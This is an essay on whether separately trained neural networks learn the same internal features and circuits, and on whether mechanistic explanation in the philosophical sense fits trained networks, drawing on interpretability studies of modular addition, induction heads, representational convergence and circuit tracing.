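Scaling laws describe only how well a network performs, and two networks can reach the same loss but work differently inside. Researchers who study the insides of networks often start from the hypothesis of universality, that networks trained separately on similar tasks develop the same internal features and circuits. A feature is something in the input that part of a network responds to, such as a curved edge or a repeated word. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. If universality holds, researchers can use a circuit found in one network to predict what they will find in others, but if it fails, their findings may apply only to the network they studied.

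Repeated training runs can serve as replays. Researchers can keep the data, the architecture (the network's layout) and the training method the same and change only the random seed, or they can give two networks different training histories and then finish both with the same training. Changing the seed is the closest match to Lenski's 12 populations of *E. coli*, but those began as copies of one clone, whereas networks with different seeds usually start with different parameters. Beatty defined strong contingency for a single starting point, so a difference between networks with different seeds does not quite fit his definition. It comes close because engineers draw the starting parameters for every run in the same random way and don't steer any run towards a particular solution.

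### Comparing two networks

When a network processes an input, each unit produces a number called its activation, and the activations in a layer make up that layer's representation of the input. Researchers can't just compare the fifth unit of one network with the fifth unit of another, because the numbering is arbitrary. As Bali, Stanley and colleagues explain in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026), swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. Networks can also spread the same information over their units in different proportions. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared separately trained copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model, and found that their internal axes differed by what looked like a random rotation.

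Some individual units, called neurons, still match across separately trained networks. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) recorded neuron activations in five separately trained copies of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on five million tokens. For each neuron in one copy, they found the neuron in another copy whose activations correlated with it most closely. They then randomly mixed the other copy's neurons and found the best correlation again. They called a neuron universal if the first correlation exceeded the second by more than 0.5. For example, a neuron with a best correlation of 0.8 before mixing and 0.2 after would qualify, because the difference is 0.6.

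By this standard, 4.7% of neurons were universal after 100,000 training steps and 5.7% after 300,000, but the figure depends heavily on the threshold. At 300,000 steps, it was 11.3% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.4% with a threshold of 0.6. Over 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint. Switching off universal neurons changed the model's predictions far more than switching off other neurons did.

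Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, compares whole layers without matching any units. Researchers show both networks the same inputs. For each network, they make a table of how similar its representations of every two inputs are, multiplying the two activations of each unit and adding up the products. They centre each table so that its rows and columns average zero, and then calculate

CKA = ⟨K₁, K₂⟩ / (‖K₁‖ ‖K₂‖).

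Here K₁ and K₂ are the centred tables, ⟨K₁, K₂⟩ is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The score is 1 if the tables are proportional and 0 if the products sum to 0.

Suppose each network has only one unit. The first network's activation is 1 for a cat, 0 for a dog and −1 for a car. If the second network's activations are −1, 0 and 1, CKA is 1, because reversing every sign leaves the table unchanged. If they are 1, −1 and 0, CKA is only 0.25, because the second network puts the car between the cat and the dog. Rotating a representation doesn't change the score either. CKA therefore measures how similarly two networks arrange inputs, but a high score doesn't show that they use the same units or carry out the same calculation.

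### Clocks and pizzas

Researchers have examined universality most closely in networks that learn modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. With 59 numbers, counting starts again at 0 after 58, so 40 + 30 gives 11. A network can solve this by rotation. It represents a number a as the angle θₐ = 2πfa/59, where the frequency f is a whole number, and so as the point (cos θₐ, sin θₐ) on a circle. Turning that point through the angle for b gives the angle for a + b, and full turns drop out by themselves, as the task requires. The calculation involves multiplication, since

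cos(θₐ + θ_b) = cos θₐ cos θ_b − sin θₐ sin θ_b.

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered transformers trained on this task and described a circuit of this kind, later known as the Clock. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, use attention to combine information from different positions in the input.

In the same year, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues reported that some networks trained on the same data used a different circuit, the Pizza. It adds the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates, which gives

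(cos θₐ + cos θ_b, sin θₐ + sin θ_b).

The length of this vector is 2|cos((θₐ − θ_b)/2)|, so it depends on how far apart the two numbers are. Both 10 + 20 and 0 + 30 equal 30, but with f = 1 the vector's length is about 1.72 for the first pair and only 0.05 for the second. Networks can make up for short vectors like this because they learn several groups of neurons with different frequencies. With f = 2, for example, the length for 0 and 30 is almost 2.

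This looked like a counterexample to universality, but it was not a pure replay because the networks had different architectures. Those that seemed to learn the Clock algorithm had ordinary attention, whose weights depend on the input, while those that learned the Pizza algorithm had attention fixed at equal weights.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that both kinds of network actually learn the Pizza. They start from an earlier finding that each neuron in the first layer receives an input of roughly cos(θₐ + φ) + cos(θ_b + ψ), where φ and ψ are fixed shifts that belong to that neuron. If the two shifts are equal, this becomes

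(cos θₐ + cos θ_b) cos φ − (sin θₐ + sin θ_b) sin φ.

Every neuron with the same frequency then combines the same two quantities, the coordinates of the Pizza, and together the neurons arrange all pairs of numbers in a flat disc. If the shifts are unrelated, the neurons combine four quantities and arrange the pairs on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Adding the coordinates for a to those for b flattens the torus into the disc.

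The algebra does not determine whether the shifts are equal in practice, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained hundreds of networks from different starting points. The shifts mostly matched in networks with either kind of attention and in simpler networks that add the two vectors. In networks that place the vectors side by side, the shifts did not match, and the torus appeared. The team also examined two of Zhong's networks, one supposedly a Clock and the other a Pizza. In both, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in a group of neurons.

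This removes the best-known counterexample and bears on Beatty's argument from functional equivalence. The Clock would solve the problem just as well, but training did not produce it. The existence of an equally good alternative therefore doesn't make an outcome contingent unless training can reach that alternative.

But the universality that remains is looser than the one originally hypothesized. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest that networks may learn either one universal shape or a flattened version of it. Their comparison also leaves out which frequencies a network uses, because they relabel the inputs to put every group of neurons on a common scale.

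### What changes with the seed

In other small networks, the random seed does determine which circuit develops. An induction circuit continues repeated patterns. If a text has already contained "the cat", for example, the circuit makes "cat" more likely after the next "the". It relies on attention heads, the parts of a transformer that set how much each token draws on earlier ones. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes a transformer with three layers and one attention head per layer, which can form an induction circuit in three ways. The researchers trained it with several thousand seeds, then tested each of the three circuits alone to see which gave the lowest loss. The circuit with the lowest loss depended on the starting parameters.

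*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports a similar case in networks that learn to match opening and closing brackets. One seed produced a network in which first-layer attention performed the specialized function that the second layer performs in the others, and its accuracy over long distances was comparable. These cases fit Beatty's argument better than the citrate-eating bacteria do, because all the networks solve the same problem. They also show that universality is false as a strict rule, though it may still hold for most networks or most circuits.

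Language models show how much can stay the same despite such differences. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, studied four runs of a model with three million parameters and two layers of eight heads. All four runs developed an induction circuit, in which first-layer heads that attend to the previous token work with induction heads in the second layer:

| Run | Previous-token heads | Induction heads |
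|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |

Wang and colleagues emphasize that different attention heads do the same job in different training runs. Heads in the same layer are interchangeable and their numbers are only labels, so this finding is less significant than it seems. The runs also differ in how many heads share the job, which is a real difference in structure.

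They also measured how each head affects the prediction of particular tokens, and drew a map that places tokens with similar profiles close together. In all four runs the map was long and thin, with beginnings of words, ends of words and repeated patterns in corresponding places. All four maps also had a fin of spaces that follow other spaces. But the fin did not always develop in the same way. In only two of the runs, a cluster of spaces broke away from the rest of the map during training.

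Bali and colleagues compared attention heads on a larger scale. They trained 26 versions of a GPT-style model, 50 times each for versions with two, four or eight layers and five times each for versions with 12. For each head in one run, they found the head in the same layer of every other run that distributed its attention most similarly over 100 prompts. They averaged these similarity scores to measure how stable the head was. In one eight-layer model, the average was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth, and it rose again towards the last layer. Longer prompts lowered the scores. In later layers, removing a less stable head tended to harm the model more, although the correlations were weak.

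Heads were more alike from seed to seed in runs that used AdamW, a training method that also shrinks the parameters slightly at each step. This was especially true of the deeper models. How far universality holds for heads therefore depends partly on an engineering choice, even though that choice hardly changed the models' performance.

Bali and colleagues found more agreement in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, than in the heads. The comparison is rough because they used CKA for the residual stream and a different score for the heads. But it suggests how models with different heads can make similar predictions. The heads may divide the computation differently while their outputs still add up to much the same total.

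### Different histories with the same ending

Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, tested whether later training erases the effects of earlier training. Each pair of small image classifiers started with identical parameters and trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. One network learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same examples in the same sequence.

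Mutlu counted a pair as matched once both networks were at least 97% accurate and their accuracies differed by no more than 0.2 percentage points. Of the 20 pairs, 16 met this standard within 10,000 updates. In these pairs, CKA averaged over two layers was still only about 0.86, which is 0.139 below perfect agreement. In a separate set of five pairs, the difference from perfect agreement was 0.153 after 10,000 updates and 0.190 after 50,000. The difference did not shrink with further training, though five pairs are too few to show that it grew.

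The order of the digits was not essential to the result. In another test, both networks saw all ten digits throughout, but one began with upright images and the other with sideways ones. All five pairs matched in accuracy, and the average difference was 0.162.

The networks differed in behaviour as well as representations. After 10,000 updates, the two networks in a pair made errors on about 1.4% and 1.5% of the images and disagreed on 2.7%. If they had made the same mistakes, they would have disagreed on almost none, so most of their mistakes must have been different. Comparing only the accuracy of two networks can therefore miss differences in their individual answers.

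Mutlu also trained simple new classifiers on the frozen representations. With 500 examples of each digit, the two histories gave practically the same accuracy, so both networks had kept the information needed for the task but arranged it differently. The difference of 0.139 is harder to judge, because Mutlu gives no comparable figure for networks that differ only in their seed. It would mean less if a change of seed alone produced as much.

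### Two models that write code

Large models are rarely trained dozens of times, so researchers often compare models from different companies. *What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) examines two code-writing models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B, using 58 programming constructs in Python and 57 in Rust, such as loops and import statements. For each construct, Wilam wrote 50 prompts that used it and 50 that contained only its keyword, for example inside a comment. Wilam counted a neuron as specific to a construct if it was active whenever the construct appeared but not when only the keyword did.

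The two models largely agreed on which constructs have many specific neurons. The correlation between their rankings was 0.638 for Python and 0.673 for Rust, which is well above chance but leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. In both models, the share of specific neurons was two to three times as large for Rust as for Python. Wilam suggests that Rust's stricter syntax makes its constructs more distinctive.

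The processing happened at different depths in the two models. The specific neurons were most prominent around layers 17 to 19 of Qwen's 28 and layers 6 and 7 of DeepSeek's 32, about two-thirds of the way through one model and a fifth of the way through the other. The active groups for six Python constructs, including "break" and "import", expanded sharply in Qwen's second and third layers but stayed almost empty in DeepSeek until layers 10 to 12.

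Wilam concludes that universality holds for what models represent but not for where or how they represent it. The data support this for the two models studied but do not show what caused the differences, because the models differ in architecture, training data and starting parameters. Wilam tested the neurons' causal role only in Qwen and only for Python. Of seven constructs examined in detail, four gave clear results, two were marginal, and one failed.

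### Whether better models become more alike

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that as models improve, their representations converge toward a shared statistical model of reality, even when the models have different architectures, training objectives and kinds of data. If the hypothesis is right, then as models improve, pictures that a vision model represents as similar should increasingly have captions that a language model represents as similar.

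One way to compare a vision model with a language model is to use captioned pictures. For a given picture, researchers find the ten other pictures that the vision model represents most similarly, and the ten other captions that the language model represents most similarly to the picture's caption. They then count how many picture–caption pairs appear in both sets. With 1,001 pairs, chance would give an overlap of 1%. Huh and colleagues found a larger overlap for more capable models.

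Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger models can look more alike simply because they are wider and deeper. Width matters because the similarity measure CKA gives a positive score even to unrelated representations, and this chance score grows as the number of units rises relative to the number of inputs. Depth matters because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score. Deeper models therefore have more chances of a high score, with 144 comparisons for two 12-layer models and 1,600 for two 40-layer models.

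To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times, repeated the whole search each time, and set a threshold that scores from shuffled pairs rarely exceed. If the real score is 0.50 and the threshold is 0.40, the corrected score is (0.50 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40) ≈ 0.17. After this correction, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared for measures of overall arrangement, including CKA. It remained for neighbour overlap, but the distances between neighbours did not show the same agreement. Gröger and colleagues proposed that models converge only on which inputs are close to which.

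A few months later, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) challenged this conclusion. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA covers the whole arrangement and depends on numerical similarities. The paper therefore introduced a measure that covers the whole arrangement but ignores distances. For each model, it takes the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, called a minimum spanning tree, and then counts how many links two models share. Better models agreed more on this measure too, but agreement weakened when a shared link also had to have a similar length in both models.

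Some of that weakening comes from how strict the test is. The test weights each link in proportion to exp(−|ln(d₁/d₂)|/τ), where d₁ and d₂ are the link's rescaled lengths in the two models and τ is the tolerance. If the lengths differ by 10%, the link keeps about 91% of its weight with τ = 1 but less than 0.01% with τ = 0.01. Two models can therefore fail the stricter test even when their distances are roughly the same.

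Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that such studies disagree because their measures set different standards. Two models can give every input the same neighbours but at different distances, so a result on one measure need not contradict a result on another. They also found that about 88% of the tree links that models shared connected an input to its single nearest neighbour, so the tree measure mostly repeats the local one. Correcting the best score over all layers can also remove a real trend. When they compared fixed layers instead, corrected CKA could still rise with the size of the language model, so they consider overall convergence an open question.

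Even neighbour overlap collapses on larger sets of inputs if the number of neighbours stays the same, another 2026 study found. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this to scale. The ten nearest of 1,000 inputs are the closest 1%, but the ten nearest of 100,000 are the closest 0.01%, a much finer comparison. The evidence that models share neighbours is therefore good for moderately similar inputs and weaker for very similar ones.

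### What the agreement comes from

Separately trained networks are most alike in overall performance and in which inputs they represent as related. They are less alike in the exact distances between inputs and in how heads in the middle layers distribute attention, and least alike in their individual neurons. As with Lenski's bacteria, part of this pattern follows from logic, because a broad description fits more cases than a detailed one. But logic doesn't explain why four language models should sort their tokens in the same way, or why items that are neighbours in a vision model should also be neighbours in a language model.

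The data best explain the shared neighbours. Shuffling the captions reduces the overlap to chance without changing either architecture, so the agreement must come from what the pictures and captions have in common. The ranking of code constructs probably has a similar source, because both models learned to predict programs in the same two languages.

Architecture has a clearer influence on the form of a solution. In modular addition, networks trained on the same task and data produced a disc if they added the two numbers' vectors and a torus if they placed them side by side. The task explains what these networks have in common, a circular arrangement of the answers at the output. Wang and colleagues credit both architecture and data for the shared plan of their four language models. That is plausible, but all four runs used the same architecture and data, so comparing them cannot separate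 the two influences.

A network's internal structure depends on its training objective as well as its training data. Shi and colleagues proved, for a simplified model, that two learners with different training objectives can agree on which inputs are closer together but disagree on the distances. Several of their predictions failed in trained networks that did not meet the proof's assumptions, so this is only a possible explanation.

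Some of the remaining agreement may exist because engineers use similar methods. Simon and colleagues observe that universal behaviour has become more apparent as those methods have converged, and the effect of AdamW on attention heads shows that a training method can make networks more alike.

Wilam's results suggest that a list of the constructs with the most specific neurons in one code model is a useful guide to another, but that researchers will have to search each new model for the layers where such neurons appear.

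## Whether mechanistic explanation fits trained networks

Researchers who search networks for circuits usually call their work mechanistic interpretability. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues hold in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) that the field's ultimate goal is the kind of explanation that Machamer, Darden and Craver described in 2000. But Machamer and colleagues were writing about cells, whereas a network only does arithmetic. The induction circuit is a good test of whether this kind of explanation fits networks, because it has only two main parts and researchers have looked for it in many models.

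### The induction circuit

Suppose that a text runs A B C A B, where each letter stands for a token. An induction circuit makes C the likely next token, whatever A, B and C happen to be. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) produced such a circuit in a transformer with just two attention heads, one in each of its two layers. It works in three steps:

1. At every position, the head in the first layer copies information about the token before it. The position that holds C now also carries the information that B came just before. Researchers call this head a previous-token head.
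2. At the second B, the head in the second layer compares the current token with the information added in step 1. Only C's position matches. This is the induction head.
3. The induction head copies C from that position to the current one, which raises the probability of C.

A head uses softmax to turn its match scores into shares of attention. If C's position scores 5 and the other four positions score 0, C's position receives e⁵/(e⁵ + 4) ≈ 97% of the attention. If someone disables the previous-token head, nothing matches, all five positions score 0, and each receives 20%. The circuit needs two layers because C's position holds no information about B until the first head copies it there.

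Most of the 2000 definition applies easily:

| Condition | What meets it in the induction circuit |
|---|---|
| Entities | The two heads, and the residual stream that carries information between layers |
| Activities | Comparing, copying and adding |
| Organization | The previous-token head comes in an earlier layer, and the induction head uses its output |
| Starting condition | A text in which the current token has occurred before |
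| Finishing condition | A high probability for the token that followed it last time |

The circuit is also more regular than a synapse, which often fails to release neurotransmitter for no known reason. A network that receives the same text twice computes the same probabilities, as long as the computer does the arithmetic in the same order.

The main doubt is whether a network's calculations count as activities. Philosophers generally agree that a mathematical proof is not a mechanism, and *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that a complete record of a network's calculation is a formal proof that this input gives that output. But a computer also has to carry out the calculation, layer by layer. A researcher can change a number partway through and watch the later numbers change, which makes copying in a network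 more like binding in a synapse than a line in a proof.

### Testing the circuit

To record from a head, which is one half of Craver's test for the parts of a mechanism, researchers give the model a sequence of N tokens twice in a row. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) used 1,000 common tokens and calculated each head's induction score,

I = (1/(N − 1)) Σ a(i, i − N + 1),

where a(i, j) is the share of attention that position i gives to position j, and the sum runs over the second copy except its last token. The score is the average attention to the token that came next the first time. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found a head with a score of at least 0.87 in all eight small language models it examined, against about 0.01 for a random head.

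A high score shows what a head attends to, but not whether the model relies on it. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) therefore removed eight or nine previous-token heads from each of three models and measured how often the model's first choice correctly continued an artificial repeated sequence:

| Model | Intact | Without previous-token heads | Without as many random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
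| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

The Pythia result is what the proposed mechanism predicts. The OLMoE result is less convincing, because removing random heads also destroyed most of the model's ability. All three models did so poorly at the task before any heads were removed that their performance could not drop much.

Parts other than heads also matter. In the smallest model that *Reading Without a Reader* examined, removing the best induction head lowered a score for copying by 1.41, but removing the block of ordinary neurons in the same layer lowered it by 2.16. Those neurons could be part of the mechanism, or they could be like the heartbeat in Craver's example, which a person needs to complete words and to do everything else. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure, specificity, that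 helps to distinguish these cases. It divides a part's effect on one behaviour by the sum of its effects on that behaviour and several others. If removing the neurons damaged copying and three other tasks equally, their specificity for copying would be only 0.25.

How much the circuit explains also depends on the behaviour in question. Researchers have often connected induction heads with in-context learning, a model's ability to use what appears earlier in its input. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) separates two forms of this ability. One is the general improvement in prediction that comes with a longer text. In all three models tested, removing induction heads reduced this improvement more than removing function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the task that a set of examples illustrates. The other form, learning a task from a few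 examples, depended more on function-vector heads. The induction circuit is therefore a mechanism for continuing sequences and only part of the explanation of in-context learning.

### From Dallas to Austin

Most of what a large language model does has no such obvious parts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024. The model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first identify the state as Texas, or it might have memorized the answer.

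The neurons were little help because most are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues instead used a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. They trained a replacement model in which 30 million features stand in for the neurons. Each feature is active on few inputs, and many have a recognizable meaning. They then drew an attribution graph, which shows how the active features affect one another and the answer. They discarded the weak connections and grouped similar features by hand.

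The graph showed a two-step route through Texas alongside a shortcut. The researchers checked it by intervening on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features identified from a sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

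The swap is the strongest evidence, because changing the middle step of the chain produces the predicted new answer. Some of the other checks are weaker than they look, because the technique holds the earlier layers at their altered values, which guarantees some of the predicted effects on other features. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

They estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for roughly a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Machamer and colleagues would call such a graph a sketch, since it has gaps that its makers could not fill. Some of its nodes only record the difference between the replacement model and the real one, and nobody can interpret them. The method also took the attention patterns as given. A graph of an induction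 circuit would therefore show that C's position influenced the answer but would leave out the main point, which is why the second B attended to that position.

Later work has concentrated on this gap. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added an explanation of attention patterns to the graphs. In April 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna) announced circuit tracing with attention on Neuronpedia, a public platform for interpretability research. Barez and colleagues describe another approach from 2026, in which researchers retrained a language model so that each attention head attends to only a few tokens. The retrained model performed almost as well as the original and had simpler graphs, but those graphs may not describe how the original works.

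Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports a preliminary finding that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether changing the feature will steer the model's behaviour. This could help researchers choose which features to study.

Barez and colleagues still list incompleteness among the method's main limitations, because the replacement features only approximate the neurons. They add that circuits found by any method typically explain 60 to 80% of the variation in a behaviour. This is compatible with Anthropic's figure of a quarter, which is the share of prompts that yielded any satisfying explanation.

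### Parts that are not given in advance

A vesicle has a membrane around it, so a biologist can pick it out before knowing what it does. The neurons of a network are just as easy to pick out, but they often don't correspond to anything the network represents. Two neurons can represent three features if each feature has its own direction, 120 degrees from the others:

(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87), (−0.5, −0.87).

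The first neuron's activation is then −0.5 for both the second and third features, so nobody could tell them apart from that neuron alone. This arrangement works well as long as the features rarely occur together.

Researchers therefore look for directions instead of neurons, but their results depend partly on their choices. Williams and colleagues discuss feature splitting, in which changing the settings divides one feature into several narrower ones, with no agreed way to decide which version is right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that sparse autoencoders, a widely used tool for finding features, are built on the assumption that few features are active at once and that each has a direction.

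Franklin-Hall's objection about arbitrary quarters of a biological neuron becomes a practical problem for trained networks, because their neurons may themselves be arbitrary divisions. The best reply is again to judge a division by the interventions it makes possible. Exchanging the Texas features for California features changed the network's answer in a predictable way, and there is no reason to expect the same from exchanging arbitrary groups of neurons.

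### Several circuits for one behaviour

Interventions may still leave too many candidate explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to test every possible circuit. They ran each circuit without the rest of the network and found 85 that got every answer right. When they tried to read the neurons in these circuits as logic gates, they found an average of about 536 consistent readings per circuit.

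The same neuron can be interpreted as computing different logical functions. For example, a neuron might add two inputs, each of which is 0 or 1, so that its activation is the number of inputs that are 1. The neuron computes OR if we count any activation above 0.5 as "true", and AND if we set the boundary at 1.5. Both interpretations fit every observation, and the number of possible interpretations of a network multiplies with each additional neuron.

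Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that respond to interventions exactly as the algorithm's steps would. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. In further experiments, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates.

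Some of this variety is ordinary redundancy. With only six hidden neurons, the 85 circuits must overlap, and a circuit that can perform the task alone may not be the one that performs it in the intact network. The competing logic gates are a more serious problem. Saying that the neuron adds its inputs avoids the choice between OR and AND, but it makes the explanation more like the arithmetic it was meant to simplify.

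Preferring the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation either. Méloux and colleagues concede that their networks are very different from language models, but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should show why. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. They suggest that researchers might accept several explanations if each helps them predict or control the network.

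### Bottoming out in arithmetic

Biologists work down to activities that people in their field consider unproblematic, whereas interpretability researchers start at the lowest level, because they can follow every multiplication in a network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a complete record of these operations the "straightforward explanation." It is always available, but it is too long and detailed to help anyone understand the network.

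Researchers already know the operations in a trained network, so it has no unknown step like the one between calcium and the release of neurotransmitter. They lack a higher-level description of those operations. This supports Machamer and colleagues' view that the lowest level is never enough. Their idea of bottoming out gives little guidance, though, because researchers have to decide how much detail to leave out rather than how much further down to go.

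### Whether a network has one true explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability by four conditions. Its explanations must be about the model itself, not a larger system that uses it, and must refer to things that really exist in the model. They must also be causal-mechanistic, tracing how each step leads to the next without gaps, and they must be falsifiable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast causal-mechanistic explanation with explanation by laws, so by their definition a scaling law does not mechanistically explain a model's loss, however accurately it predicts that loss.

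Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, instead define the field as translating a network's computations into algorithms that humans can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave open whether such a translation is always possible. A network might depend on concepts that no human could grasp, in which case its mechanisms would exist but be of little use to us. They call the contrary assumption Explanatory Optimism and don't argue for it, but they think the field needs at least a weak version of it to succeed.

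They argue that each network contains one true explanation of its behaviour, which researchers should try to match at every layer, not only in the output. They reason that if an explanation correctly predicts the activations layer by layer, it would be a miracle for it to be badly wrong. This is a good reason to trust such an explanation, but not to believe that it is the only one. They could reply to Méloux and colleagues that a logic gate ignores most of the information in a neuron's activation, so few of the competing readings would pass a stricter test. But the strictest test would leave only the straightforward explanation, which is unhelpful.

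Williams and colleagues reject the search for a single true decomposition. Since mechanisms contain other mechanisms, descriptions at several levels can all be correct. Drawing on Sandra Mitchell's later work on pluralism, they propose judging a decomposition by how well it serves a particular purpose, such as controlling a model's output or detecting deception. Feature splitting may then be harmless, since broad and narrow features can both be useful. This is convincing for descriptions at different levels, but it doesn't resolve the problem raised by the XOR network, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations of the same behaviour with the same kind of simplification, and these still conflicted.

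Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott called the search for mechanisms misguided in 2025, charging it with reductionism. Williams and colleagues reply that a mechanism need not be at a low level. That is a fair reply, but a sceptic can still object that a higher-level mechanism needs parts, and a large network may not have any set of parts that is both small enough to describe and complete enough to account for what the network does. Barez and colleagues give this objection some support, since they attribute the incompleteness of circuits to redundant pathways and to representations spread over many components.

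Mechanists can reply that biologists explain brains and bodies even though these are full of redundancy too. They can also point to the Texas swap, which would be hard to understand if no part of the model represented the state. The sceptic's best answer is that Anthropic chose its examples from the minority of prompts where the method worked. The account of Machamer and colleagues therefore fits some of what networks do, but we cannot conclude from these successes that it fits most of what they do.

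### From one network to another

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka hope that universality will let researchers apply findings from small models to large ones. This hope is partly justified for the induction circuit. A researcher studying an unfamiliar transformer language model has good reason to expect induction heads, and can be confident that the circuit will span at least two attention layers. But the circuit's position and number of heads can vary even between training runs. Barez and colleagues say that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models, although the principle stays the same.

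Changing the type of model can change how the circuit is organized. Masked diffusion language models fill in missing tokens anywhere in a text, so they can use the text on both sides of a gap. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) found that small models of this type have both a previous-token head and a next-token head in the first layer, and that both supply information to induction heads in the second. Removing either one shifts the prediction towards the token that the other favours. Daniel Steel advises comparing mechanisms where they are most likely to differ, which here means checking whether the new model can attend to later tokens.

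The route from Dallas to Austin supports much weaker expectations. Lindsey and colleagues call their cases existence proofs because each case shows that a mechanism operates in one model in certain contexts. Another model that answers "Austin" may rely mostly on the shortcut, and researchers would have to repeat the California swap to find out.
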